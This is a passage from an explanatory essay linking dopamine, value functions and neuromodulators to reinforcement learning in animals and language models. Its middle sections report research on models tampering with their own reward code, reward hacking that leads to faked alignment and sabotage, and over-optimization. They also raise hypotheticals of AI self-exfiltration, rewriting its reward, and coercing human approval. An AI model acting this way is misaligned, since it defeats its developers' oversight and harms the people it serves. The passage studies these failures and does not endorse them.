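In the TD account, a burst of dopamine changes the strength of synapses, so the animal behaves differently the next day. In a language model, the corresponding signal is the advantage, which the training program calculates outside the model and uses to change the weights. The "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues describe carry information that a probe can read while the weights stay fixed. When the activity of one of these neurons drops at a mistake, the drop doesn't make the model less likely to repeat the mistake in its next conversation.

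Llama's TD feature comes closer to dopamine's role, because switching it off impaired learning from earlier rounds, but that learning lasts only as long as the prompt. Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the value neurons in a model's earlier layers and found that a dopamine neuron's peaks and dips moved. This suggests that the two kinds of neuron are connected, but it doesn't show what the dopamine neurons do. The equivalent of the optogenetic experiments on dopamine would be to activate the model's dopamine neurons after some choice and see whether it made that choice more often.

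Engineers can use such signals in training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that estimates value from the model's internal activity and uses the estimate to calculate advantages. It scored higher on average than PPO with a separate critic. The internal signal affects the weights here only because the training program uses it to update them.

### Monitoring confidence

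The value neurons could help people judge when to trust a model. Xu and colleagues measured how often a method gives a higher score to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, while asking the model how confident it was averaged only 0.52. A warning based on the neurons could therefore come before the model starts to answer, and it would be more reliable than one based on the model's stated confidence.

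It would still often be wrong, since a score of 0.67 means putting one pair in three in the wrong order. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the four models it beat the value neurons on both sets. Predictions improve once the answer is complete. In a separate test, scores at that point were mostly above 0.8.

The dopamine neurons can also help choose among possible next steps. When a program generated four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one the dopamine probe scored highest, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when it chose at random.

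Both probes need training examples with known right answers, and Xu and colleagues haven't tested them on open-ended writing. They add that a probe may need retraining after the model changes. A probe also learns to predict the grader's verdict, so if a program passes its tests by cheating, the training data will count it as a success, and a high score for the next such program won't reveal the cheating.

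None of this shows that the model wants reward. A bookmaker can estimate a horse's chances, and revise the estimate during the race, without caring whether the horse wins. Xu and colleagues also found that the value neurons largely predate training on rewards. They compared the top 1% of neurons in a base model with the top 1% in a version later trained by reinforcement learning. Of all the neurons in either set, 28% were in both, against 0.5% expected by chance. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, which describes the maze experiment by Han and colleagues, similarly reports that the direction separating good outcomes from bad ones had largely the same effects when the researchers trained the model on examples instead of rewards. Finding an estimate of success inside a model doesn't settle whether training can turn reward into a goal.

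### Emotions as a value function

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that emotions give people something AI lacks. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has hardcoded. He said machine learning had no great equivalent, because value functions did not play a very prominent role in training at the time.

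His main argument for value functions doesn't depend on the brain. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach and then concludes that it won't work, a value function can discourage the approach without waiting for a final answer. He expected developers to adopt value functions if they hadn't already, and the critic used for GLM-5.2 is an example. But he also said anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly. He considered the poor generalization of AI models a more fundamental problem.

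The comparison with emotions is harder to assess because it rests on one case recalled in conversation and conflates two parts of a learner. A value function is learned, so whatever evolution hardcoded is more like a reward function, or a fixed influence on how people learn and choose. Sutskever gave hunger as a possible example, and added that it guides people badly where food is abundant. Training a critic to predict right answers would not produce anything like hunger.

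The probes show that language models have some estimates of how well they are doing, though these concern the chance of getting a right answer. The man in Sutskever's example could still solve puzzles, but he struggled with choices such as which socks to wear, where there is no right answer to predict.

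## How learned values come apart from reward

An actor-critic learner that plans ahead compares plans by their estimated value, V, because the reward arrives only after it acts. It then uses the reward to correct V. If V is wrong about a plan the learner has never tried, the learner follows V anyway. A cat that walks to the old cupboard after its owner has moved the tins is also following a wrong value, though it loses only a little time. Rats and people show more striking mismatches between value and reward, and AI safety researchers cite similar cases when they argue about what a trained machine would pursue.

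### A lever that predicted disgusting salt

Rats can suddenly be drawn to a cue that they have only ever associated with a disgusting taste. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed this with 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, a tube squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

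The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in this state. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their salt balance recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

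A TD learner with one stored value for each cue would have stayed away from the lever. Suppose the salt gives a reward of −1, so the lever's value is −1. The injections change the reward for salt to +1, but the lever's value stays at −1 until a prediction error corrects it. If the lever appears and no salt follows, the error is 0 − (−1) = +1. Repeating this brings the lever's value closer to 0 but never above it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rat would have to taste the salt twice before the lever's value became positive.

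The rats must therefore have remembered that the lever predicted strong salt, not just that it was bad. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) calls this *model-based* evaluation, working out a value from knowledge of what leads to what. Ordinary model-based planning doesn't fully explain the rats' behavior, because their only memories of strong salt were unpleasant. They had to combine the remembered taste with their current need for salt to get a value they had never experienced.

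Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt did not perform an action that would get them some until they had tasted salt again. An animal's attraction to a cue and its decision about what to work for may therefore rest on different estimates of the same reward.

*Reward Bases* explains the result without model-based evaluation, by weighting a stored salt value by the current need for salt. If the lever has a salt value of 1 and the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever's total value immediately changes from −1 to +1. This explanation requires the learner to have an innate category for salt, which is plausible because the body needs salt to survive. So the experiment rules out a single stored value for each cue, but not stored values in general.

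### A multiplier for wanting

Berridge's own explanation is *incentive salience*, the pull that makes a cue attractive and hard to ignore. It is the technical name for "wanting". Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, calculate it from a remembered reward, r, and a positive number, κ (kappa), which depends on the animal's present state. The model has two versions:

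wanting = κr + γV(next)

wanting = (r + log κ) + γV(next)

When κ is 1, both versions reduce to the ordinary value. The first version multiplies the remembered reward by κ, which suits changes in strength, as when hunger makes food more attractive. It can't explain the salt result, because multiplying a negative reward by a positive κ never makes it positive. The second version adds log κ instead, so if log κ is 2 and nothing else follows, a remembered reward of −1 becomes a wanting of +1.

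Multiplying by a negative number would also change the sign, but it would reverse the animal's preferences among salty drinks. If three drinks are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the worst drink the best. Adding 4 makes them worth 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order.

The model describes the reversal better than it explains it, because the modeller has to choose a κ large enough to produce the reversal. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't fully explained how a particular need, such as salt hunger, picks out the right cues.

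Dopamine's role in the reversal is uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the lack of salt together activated the ventral tegmental area, one of the two main sources of dopamine. But they measured a protein that neurons make after they have been active, which doesn't show how much dopamine the neurons released. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The dopamine response to salt changed as soon as the rats lacked salt, but a response to the cue developed only after long experience of salt as good. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite.

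The evidence is better for needs that animals know well. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. They then activated a group of hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had eaten. The average dopamine response to the food tone rose to about two and a half times its earlier size, while the response to the water tone didn't change significantly. Most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones, so the brain doesn't seem to use separate dopamine neurons for food and water.

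*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse effect in rats that had eaten their fill. Their dopamine response to a food cue fell quickly, without any further pairings of the cue and the food. A bodily need can therefore change the dopamine response to a cue before the animal can relearn the cue's value.

### Beliefs that train values

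Inferred values might also help to train stored ones. *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, a 2026 preprint, describes a learner with two estimates of value. One is a cached value, which the learner stores and corrects slowly by TD learning. The other is an inferred value, which it works out quickly from what it knows about its surroundings. The learner combines them when it looks ahead, but compares the result with the cached value alone:

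combined value = k × inferred value + (1 − k) × cached value

δ = r + γ × combined value of the next state − cached value of the present state

Suppose a mouse is running towards water. Its present place has a cached value of 0.1, and the next place has a cached value of 0.2 and an inferred value of 0.8. If the cached and inferred values are weighted equally (k = 0.5) and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the next place has a combined value of 0.5 and the error is +0.4. Ordinary TD learning, which uses only the cached values, would give an error of +0.1.

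The error is used to correct the cached value, so the target should be the learner's best estimate and the prediction should be the cached value itself. In simulations, this learner's cached values became accurate faster than an ordinary TD learner's. When the inferred value entered both the target and the prediction, learning was slower than with TD alone.

The model could explain dopamine ramps, the slow climbs in dopamine as an animal nears a reward. Early in training, the inferred values are ahead of the cached ones, and the gap grows towards the goal. The ramp should then fade as the cached values catch up. Guru and colleagues saw the ramps fade in mice over many sessions on a track, then return when the large and small rewards swapped places.

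In comments published with the preprint, reviewers liked the idea but raised several problems. Standard TD models can already explain some of the results, including the teleport experiment. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found seems to take both sides of the subtraction from the same source, but the new model adds an inferred value to only one side, which could make the cached values too high. The simulations also assume that inferred values change far faster than cached ones, usually with learning rates of 0.5 and 0.01 respectively. One reviewer asked why the simulation of one experiment used 0.1 instead of 0.5.

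If the model is right, an animal can come to value something before getting any reward from it. A mouse that wrongly inferred there was food behind a door would start to value the door, and would stop only after finding nothing there. A machine whose planner helped train its critic could make the same mistake. Engineers can test for this in software even if the model turns out to be wrong about dopamine.

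### "Wanting" without "liking"

Rats with almost no dopamine still like sugar but don't seek it. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments that instead made the dopamine system more active. Rats learned that one cue was followed by a second cue and then sugar. Some of them then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, which makes the dopamine system more reactive long after the drug has gone. A month later, the researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the striatum.

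These neurons normally responded most to the first cue, which signaled that sugar was coming. After repeated doses of amphetamine, their response shifted towards the second cue, during which the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish most often. A fresh dose also had this effect. The shift appeared the first few times the cues were presented again, so the rats hadn't relearned the cues' values. The neurons' response to the sugar itself didn't change, and the rats didn't like it any more than before.

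In a related experiment, amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens made rats press a lever for sugar more often, but only while a sugar cue was present. If the drug had raised the rats' general estimate of what sugar was worth, they should have pressed more between cues too.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the neural evidence, which depends on assuming that the first cue marks the moment of greatest prediction and the second the moment of greatest wanting. The salt experiments don't depend on this assumption, but liking rose along with wanting in them. The case for separating the two therefore rests on several imperfect experiments that support one another.

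The evidence is weaker for the broader claim in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) that dopamine isn't responsible for reward learning either. Optogenetic experiments have since shown that activating dopamine neurons can make animals learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* reports that stimulating these neurons as a reward arrived could reinforce behaviour, but that stimulating them in place of a cue didn't make animals seek the reward. This fits the multiplying version of Zhang's model, in which κ has no effect unless a cue already predicts a reward.

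In this theory, an animal can correctly predict that something will be worth little and pursue it anyway. Suppose a person expects a value of 6 from an evening with friends and 4 from a drug. If a drug cue doubles the drug's pull from 4 to 8, the person chooses the drug while still predicting that the evening would be worth more. A machine built with this mechanism could act against its own value estimates. The mechanism might help a robot respond quickly to a low battery, but the designer would have to decide which needs should increase a goal's pull.

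### Addiction as an error that never shrinks

The neuroscientist David Redish proposed a different account of addiction in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). In ordinary TD learning, the error at a reward shrinks as the learner comes to expect it. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine directly, so Redish assumed that they add an amount, D, that no prediction can cancel:

δ = the larger of D and (r + γV(next) − V(now) + D)

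Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1, D is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing of value follows. The prediction error is 1.2 at the first dose, 0.6 at the second, 0.3 at the third and 0.2 at every dose after that. The drug's learned value is 1.15 after four doses and rises by 0.1 with each further dose, reaching 10.75 after 100. The learned value of a natural reward of 1 would never exceed 1. This could explain why some people give up more and more for a drug they enjoy no more than they used to.

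The model also predicts that cocaine won't produce blocking. An animal that fully expects the drug still gets a positive error, so it should learn about any new cue that comes with it. But Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found blocking with cocaine in rats in 2007. Choice experiments are also a problem for the model, because animals should eventually prefer a drug whose value keeps growing to every natural reward. Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and most chose the sweet water, even after long experience with cocaine.

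These results are evidence against a prediction error that can't be cancelled being the general explanation of addiction, though it might still contribute in some cases. In 2008, Redish and colleagues proposed a broader framework that lists ten ways decision-making can go wrong in addiction. A review of heroin and cocaine argues that if the rewarding effects of every drug depended entirely on dopamine, it would be hard to explain why both rats and people respond so differently to the two drugs.

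The model is still useful to engineers because it describes a fault that training could have. If a training program mistakenly added 0.2 to every advantage, it would reinforce whatever a language model happened to do. Engineers could notice this fault because advantages should average about zero when the predictions are good.

### Does a trained system want reward?

In the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. This contradicts the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as possible. The cat that learned to follow the creak to the kitchen can come to want food without any concept of a reward signal. Similarly, a robot that gets reward for tidying might come to care about tidy rooms. If it later learned that it could set its own reward counter to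 the maximum, it would have no reason to do so unless it already cared about the counter.

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Turner set out in 2022, extends this idea to human values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. A baby that tastes juice after reaching for it develops a tendency to reach for juice it can see. As the child's understanding grows, this tendency can become a desire that guides plans, such as going to the kitchen to look for juice. On this view, a person's values are many such influences, and decisions result from competition and compromise among them.

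The salt experiment is hard to explain with the simplest version of shard theory. The rats approached a lever that had only ever come before something disgusting, so their reward history alone can't explain why they approached it. A shard theorist can reasonably reply that bodily needs also influence decisions, but that means past reinforcement isn't the only source of motives.

Turner's argument shows that a trained system need not want reward, but it doesn't rule out that the system will. Some programs plan by explicitly calculating future reward and choose actions based on the result. A capable language model may also know a lot about how its developers train it. If a system is rewarded for tidying rooms, caring about tidy rooms and caring about the reward counter would both earn reward in training. Training might favour caring about the counter because it works for every task.

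Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never done in training. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. This is rare, but it shows that training on other kinds of cheating can lead a model to tamper with its own reward.

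A 2025 result from Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner fits Turner's view better. They prompted a language model to cheat on coding problems, discarded the answers that cheated, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers without the prompt. The model then cheated more than before. It had often considered cheating in its reasoning for the honest answers, and the training apparently strengthened this reasoning along with the honest results. They used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the general idea more than the exact claim about reward.

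The most informative experiment rewarded roughly the same behaviour under instructions that described it differently. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it also pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage their work. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

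So similar rewards for similar behaviour can produce quite different systems. This is strong evidence against inferring a model's motives from its reward function. It is weaker evidence about what those motives are, because the researchers inferred them from what the model did and wrote. The finding doesn't require any theory of dopamine to be correct, so a designer could use it regardless.

### Inner and outer misalignment

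In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses *outer misalignment* to mean reward hacking, as when a program earns reward by replacing its software tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes uses *inner misalignment* to mean goal misgeneralization and traces it to the value function, which can score a plan differently than the reward function would.

Inner misalignment matters most for new kinds of plan, because training had no chance to correct the values the system assigns to them. Reward can correct such a value only after the system has carried out the plan, which is soon enough if the plan was to try a different route to the kitchen, but too late if it was for the system to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function.

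Byrnes's clearest example is people who avoid a highly addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but they have learned to see it as bad, so they never take it. Some people go further and change how rewarding a drug will be. A person with an alcohol addiction may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. They have good reasons, but an AI designer would worry about a machine that changed its own reward to protect its existing values.

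The example shows that values can overrule an immediate reward, but this can happen even when the values predict reward accurately. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10 today and −2 on each of the next ten days. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, the later losses add up to about −11.7, so the total is about −1.7. An accurate value function would therefore rank refusing the drug above taking it. To show inner misalignment, one would need to find a person who refused a drug that would bring more reward over a lifetime. Such people probably exist, since many would turn down a life of drug-induced bliss, but lifetime reward is hard to measure in a human brain.

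The distinction between learned values and reward is useful in machines because the designer can look up the reward. In one well-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agents had been rewarded for reaching the coin, as intended, so we can tell without any theory of the brain that the fault lay in what they had learned.

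### How far to shape desires

Byrnes points out that training a system for longer to fix inner misalignment makes outer misalignment worse, because the system's values fit the reward more closely. If the reward includes human approval, a system whose desires fit it perfectly might force people to approve, for instance by threatening their families. Byrnes calls fitting the reward this closely over-sculpting. Stopping training early is under-sculpting, which leaves the system with desires that depend on what it happened to experience first.

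Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a dust sensor. It has learned a value of 8 for cleaning, and its value for covering the sensor is 0 because it has never done so. Covering the sensor brings a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot's value for covering the sensor rises to 5 after it does so once by accident, 7.5 after a second accident and 8.75 after a third. The robot will still prefer cleaning if its values stop changing after the second accident, but it will prefer covering the sensor if they stop after the third.

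The designer can't choose the right moment to stop updating the robot's values without knowing what those values are, which was the original problem. Stopping after two accidents could also make other mistakes permanent, such as liking the vacuum cleaner's noise rather than clean floors. And a robot whose values never change can't learn that a new tool is worth using. Byrnes thinks a single cut-off is too crude. Limiting only some updates might work better, but someone would have to decide which ones, and Byrnes offers no solution.

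Human behaviour suggests that continued learning needn't weaken every decent motive. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers secret bargains that harm distant aliens, and would accept a speck of dust in an alien's eye to save 100,000 people from HIV but refuse to destroy an inhabited planet for a cup of bubble tea. An AI that gets reward each time it breaks a rule unnoticed would learn to break more rules. Byrnes suspects that people differ from such an AI because their social drives respond to their own thoughts, so even a secret betrayal feels bad.

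The danger of over-shaping has some direct experimental support. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained a second, imperfect model to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the second model. Its scores kept rising, but the first model's scores peaked and then fell, so stopping at the peak would have given the best answers by that measure.

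The researchers could find the peak only because they had the true scores. Developers usually have to estimate the peak from human judgements on a sample of answers. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, delayed the decline, so designers have reason to improve the reward before deciding how closely a system should fit it.

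## Neuromodulators as global settings of a learner

The learning rate of 0.5 and the discount factor of 0.9 in the earlier examples were picked by hand. Engineers also pick these values for real systems, often by trial and error, and values that suit one task can work badly for another. Animals adapt to new surroundings without an engineer to retune them. Doya (1999) suggested in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* that neuromodulators do this tuning, and set out the idea in full in a 2002 paper that has shaped the field since.

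### Four chemicals, four quantities

Doya assigned one quantity in reinforcement learning to each of four neuromodulators. Noradrenaline is another name for norepinephrine.

| Neuromodulator | Quantity | When it is low | When it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | TD error, δ | Things went worse than expected | Things went better than expected |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Only the near future counts | The distant future counts too |
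| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β (beta) | Choices are nearly random | The best-looking action nearly always wins |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Learning is slow and memory stable | Learning is quick, and so is forgetting |

The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly the learner favors actions with higher values. A common rule makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of β times the action's value. Suppose going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1. The learner goes left half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. Random choices lose reward when the learner already knows the best action, but they let it discover when another action has become better.

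Every setting involves a trade-off of this kind. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from Doya's institute, OIST, gives some rules of thumb. To average over the last 20 outcomes, a learner needs a learning rate of about 1/20. If the goal is about 10 steps away, the discount factor γ should be about 1 − 1/10, or 0.9, and for 100 steps it should be 0.99. But far-sighted learners are harder to train. If every step brings a reward of 1, the value of a state is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Small mistakes in estimating a value of 100 can easily swamp a reward of 1 in the prediction error.

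The best learning rate also changes from moment to moment. The forum post *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)* compares somebody fighting a lion with somebody sitting by a campfire. The person fighting the lion has much more to gain from learning quickly.

Doya's scheme pairs neuromodulators with settings but doesn't explain how the brain could tell that a setting needs to change. Doya expected reinforcement learning theory to help answer that question. A later theory of acetylcholine and noradrenaline starts from this problem.

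### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) proposes that acetylcholine signals *expected uncertainty* and noradrenaline signals *unexpected uncertainty*. If you know that a weather forecast is sometimes wrong, your doubt about it is expected uncertainty, and one mistake is no reason to stop trusting it. If the climate shifts and the forecast is suddenly wrong most days, your doubt is unexpected uncertainty, and you have reason to look for another source.

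They worked out the theory for a task with coloured arrows. On each trial, several arrows appear, pointing left or right, and then a light comes on at one side. The arrow of one colour predicts the side with some reliability, and the rest are irrelevant. The experimenter occasionally changes the predictive colour without telling the observer. When the arrow the observer has been relying on points the wrong way, the observer has to decide whether this was a chance error or the predictive colour has changed.

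In the model, acetylcholine (ACh) is the estimated chance that the trusted arrow is wrong, and noradrenaline (NE) is the doubt that it is still the right arrow to trust. The observer should conclude that the colour has changed if

NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If the arrow has been wrong on 1% of trials, the threshold is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so a little doubt is enough for the observer to give up on the arrow. If it has been wrong on 30% of trials, the threshold rises to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, so the observer needs more evidence.

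Several drug experiments fit the model. People and animals respond faster to a target when a cue has pointed to its location than when it has pointed elsewhere. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, shrinks this advantage, and scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, enlarges it. Rats given idazoxan, which raises noradrenaline, were quicker to notice that the cues marking the way through a maze had changed. Yu and Dayan knew of these results when they built the model, so the results support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

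In their simulations, halving noradrenaline made the simulated observer stick with the old colour, and halving acetylcholine made it raise false alarms, but halving both did less harm than halving either one. Similarly, earlier experiments had found that a drug that lowers noradrenaline reduced memory problems in animals with damage to the acetylcholine system. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, cite a more recent test in which blocking noradrenaline impaired performance when events became unexpected. They describe the experimental picture as far from complete.

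Yu and Dayan point out a weakness in their account. Their acetylcholine signal combines uncertainty from ignorance, which experience reduces, with uncertainty from chance, which it doesn't. A learner should treat these very differently. It's worth learning a new colleague's habits quickly, but watching more flips of a coin you know is fair won't help you predict the next one.

The two theories also disagree about noradrenaline. In Doya's scheme, more noradrenaline makes choices less random. This fits brief bursts, which accompany focused work on a task, but a high background level goes with distraction and exploration. *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* (Dayan and Yu, 2005) treats the bursts separately from the slow signal that the environment has changed. If this is right, the effect of more noradrenaline depends on how long the increase lasts.

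### Serotonin and the learning rate

Doya matched serotonin to the discount factor, and some experiments do link it to waiting for delayed rewards. Other experiments link serotonin to the learning rate, which Doya had matched to acetylcholine.

*An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed an experiment in which mice chose between two ports. One port gave water with a probability of 0.4 per trial and the other 0.1, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. At one port, the mice also received a second of light through a fibre in the dorsal raphe nucleus. The light activated serotonin neurons in four of the mice. The other four were controls that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

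The original analysis had found that the light didn't change which port the mice preferred. Iigaya and colleagues noticed that the mice chose in two ways. If they started the next trial within about seven seconds, they mostly stayed after a win and switched after a loss, with little regard for earlier trials. After a longer pause, their choices reflected dozens of past trials. Only these choices showed that the mice had learned more from outcomes that came with the light.

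A change in learning rate affects values differently from an extra reward. Suppose a port has a value of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1. Water, worth 1, raises the value to 0.46, and no water lowers it to 0.36. If the light doubles the learning rate, the values become 0.52 and 0.32, so the mouse learns more from both outcomes. If the light were a reward, it would raise the port's value whether or not water came. The learning-rate model fitted the choices better than models in which the light was a reward or made the water more rewarding.

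The finding has a serious limitation besides the small number of mice. Without the light, the mice with light-sensitive neurons learned more slowly than the controls, and the light only brought them up to the controls' level. Repeated stimulation or the genetic change might have slowed them, in which case the light was correcting a deficit.

Recordings make the result more believable. *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (Matias, Lottem et al., 2017) found that serotonin neurons in mice became more active after both good and bad surprises. Such a signal could make an animal change an estimate by a lot, but it can't determine whether the estimate rises or falls. *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (Grossman, Bari and Cohen, 2022) reports that these neurons tracked two forms of uncertainty while mice chose between options. Inhibiting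 the neurons changed the animals' learning as a model with an adjustable learning rate predicted.

Even a single learning rate may be too simple. Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2022), in *Serotonin modulates asymmetric learning from reward and punishment in healthy human volunteers*, report that serotonin affects learning from good and bad outcomes differently. Serotonin signals also seem to differ between brain areas. *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex*, a study of mice, found that serotonin fibres in visual cortex responded more to what the mice saw, while fibres in another area responded more when the mice started to run. Changes in blood flow may have affected these measurements.

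Researchers now link the learning rate to more than one chemical. Coddington and colleagues attribute it to dopamine, while Jang and colleagues found that acetylcholine might set how much an animal learns from a dopamine signal. *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021) replaces Doya's original proposal for serotonin with a broader conjecture, that it signals how much time and resources an animal has. An animal with plenty of time can look further ahead, explore more, plan more carefully and learn more gradually, so serotonin would adjust many settings together.

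The last item on that list is hard to reconcile with Iigaya and colleagues' finding that stimulating serotonin neurons sped up the mice's learning. If more serotonin means more time, and more time means slower learning, stimulation should have slowed it down. Doya and colleagues acknowledge that many observations don't fit the conjecture. There is good evidence that neuromodulators influence how animals learn and choose, but little that each one controls a single setting.

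### Machines that adjust their own settings

Engineers can still use the idea of adjustable settings. Lee and colleagues say Doya's scheme may be too simple, but they combined parts of it with the work on uncertainty to build a learner called Doya-DaYu. They left out serotonin because they found no single interpretation of its role that had enough evidence.

Their learner chooses among several slot machines whose payouts change without warning. It consists of several copies that learn separately. Disagreement between the copies measures ignorance, E, and the spread of the payouts measures chance, A. The settings follow from these:

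α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average E across the machines)

Suppose A is 4 and E is 1 for every machine, so the learning rate is 0.2 and β is 1. If the payouts change and E rises to 4, the learning rate rises to 0.5 and β falls to 0.25, so the learner updates faster and tries more machines. This separates the two kinds of doubt that Yu and Dayan's acetylcholine signal combines.

Lee and colleagues report that the method works well on this task, though results varied a lot between runs. A programmer could have derived the same formulas from statistics alone. Another approach is to let training find the rule. In *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2019), a network learns by ordinary gradient descent when to change its own connections, so nobody has to decide in advance which signal corresponds to which chemical.

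### Changing the mood of a trained policy

Doya's settings mostly affect a system while it is learning. Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, wanted to change how a system behaves after its training has ended. A household robot, for example, might move quickly through an empty room and slowly near a child. They trained a policy with PPO, the actor-critic method also used for language models, and gave it three extra inputs that they call a mood. The policy learns to maximize

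J = the expected value of Σ γᵗ (b × reward − k × cost + τ × randomness)

The sum runs over all steps t. The reward gain b sets how much reward counts, and the cost gain k sets how much danger counts. The temperature τ (tau) sets how much the policy favours varied actions, so raising it has much the same effect as lowering β in Doya's scheme.

Suppose a risky route has an expected reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and a safe route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. In a reward-seeking mood, with b at 2 and k at 0.25, the risky route scores 19 and the safe one 11.75. In a cautious mood, with b at 1 and k at 2, the risky route scores 2 and the safe one 4. The policy can switch routes without any change to its weights, because it was trained with a different mood in each episode and learned to act in all of them.

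The main test was a maze game with pellets to eat and four ghosts to avoid. Fumarola and Ruan trained each method 12 times from different random starting points, or *seeds*, then froze the weights and ran the policy in the reward-seeking mood. When the critic's cost prediction triggered an alarm, a controller shifted the policy to the cautious mood over ten steps. The chance of a collision after the alarm fell from 6.1% to 1.7%, and the typical distance to the nearest ghost rose from 2.4 squares to 5.8. In a second game, with lava and monsters, deaths after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the policy lost 9.6% of the reward it would otherwise have collected from then on.

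Caution lowers the score even without an alarm. A policy that stayed in the reward-seeking mood scored 167 points in the maze and collided with a ghost in 5.8% of cases. In the cautious mood, it scored 132 points and collided in 0.9% of cases.

Fumarola and Ruan also tried using the mood only during training, to scale the prediction errors and penalties, without giving it to the policy as an input. Changing the mood after training then had no effect, because the frozen policy computes its actions only from its weights and observations, and the mood is in neither. Training a model with a heavy penalty for harm therefore doesn't give its developer a way to increase its caution later.

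Giving the policy the mood as an input doesn't guarantee that the mood will change its behaviour. Simply adding the mood to the policy's observations failed in 3 of 12 training runs, which produced policies that behaved almost the same in every mood. In the full version, the mood scales the activity inside the network's layers, and a further training term rewards different behaviour in different moods. All 12 runs of this version produced policies that responded to the mood. In the 100 steps after an alarm, the full version also had a lower cost rate (0.017) than a policy given ordinary safety training with a fixed limit on cost (0.039).

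These games are small, and real homes and roads are much harder. Still, the experiment is a fair test of the engineering idea, and its success doesn't depend on any fact about the brain. Fumarola and Ruan say their method is not a literal model of neuromodulators. They chose the three inputs because reinforcement learning already uses them.

### Borrowed names

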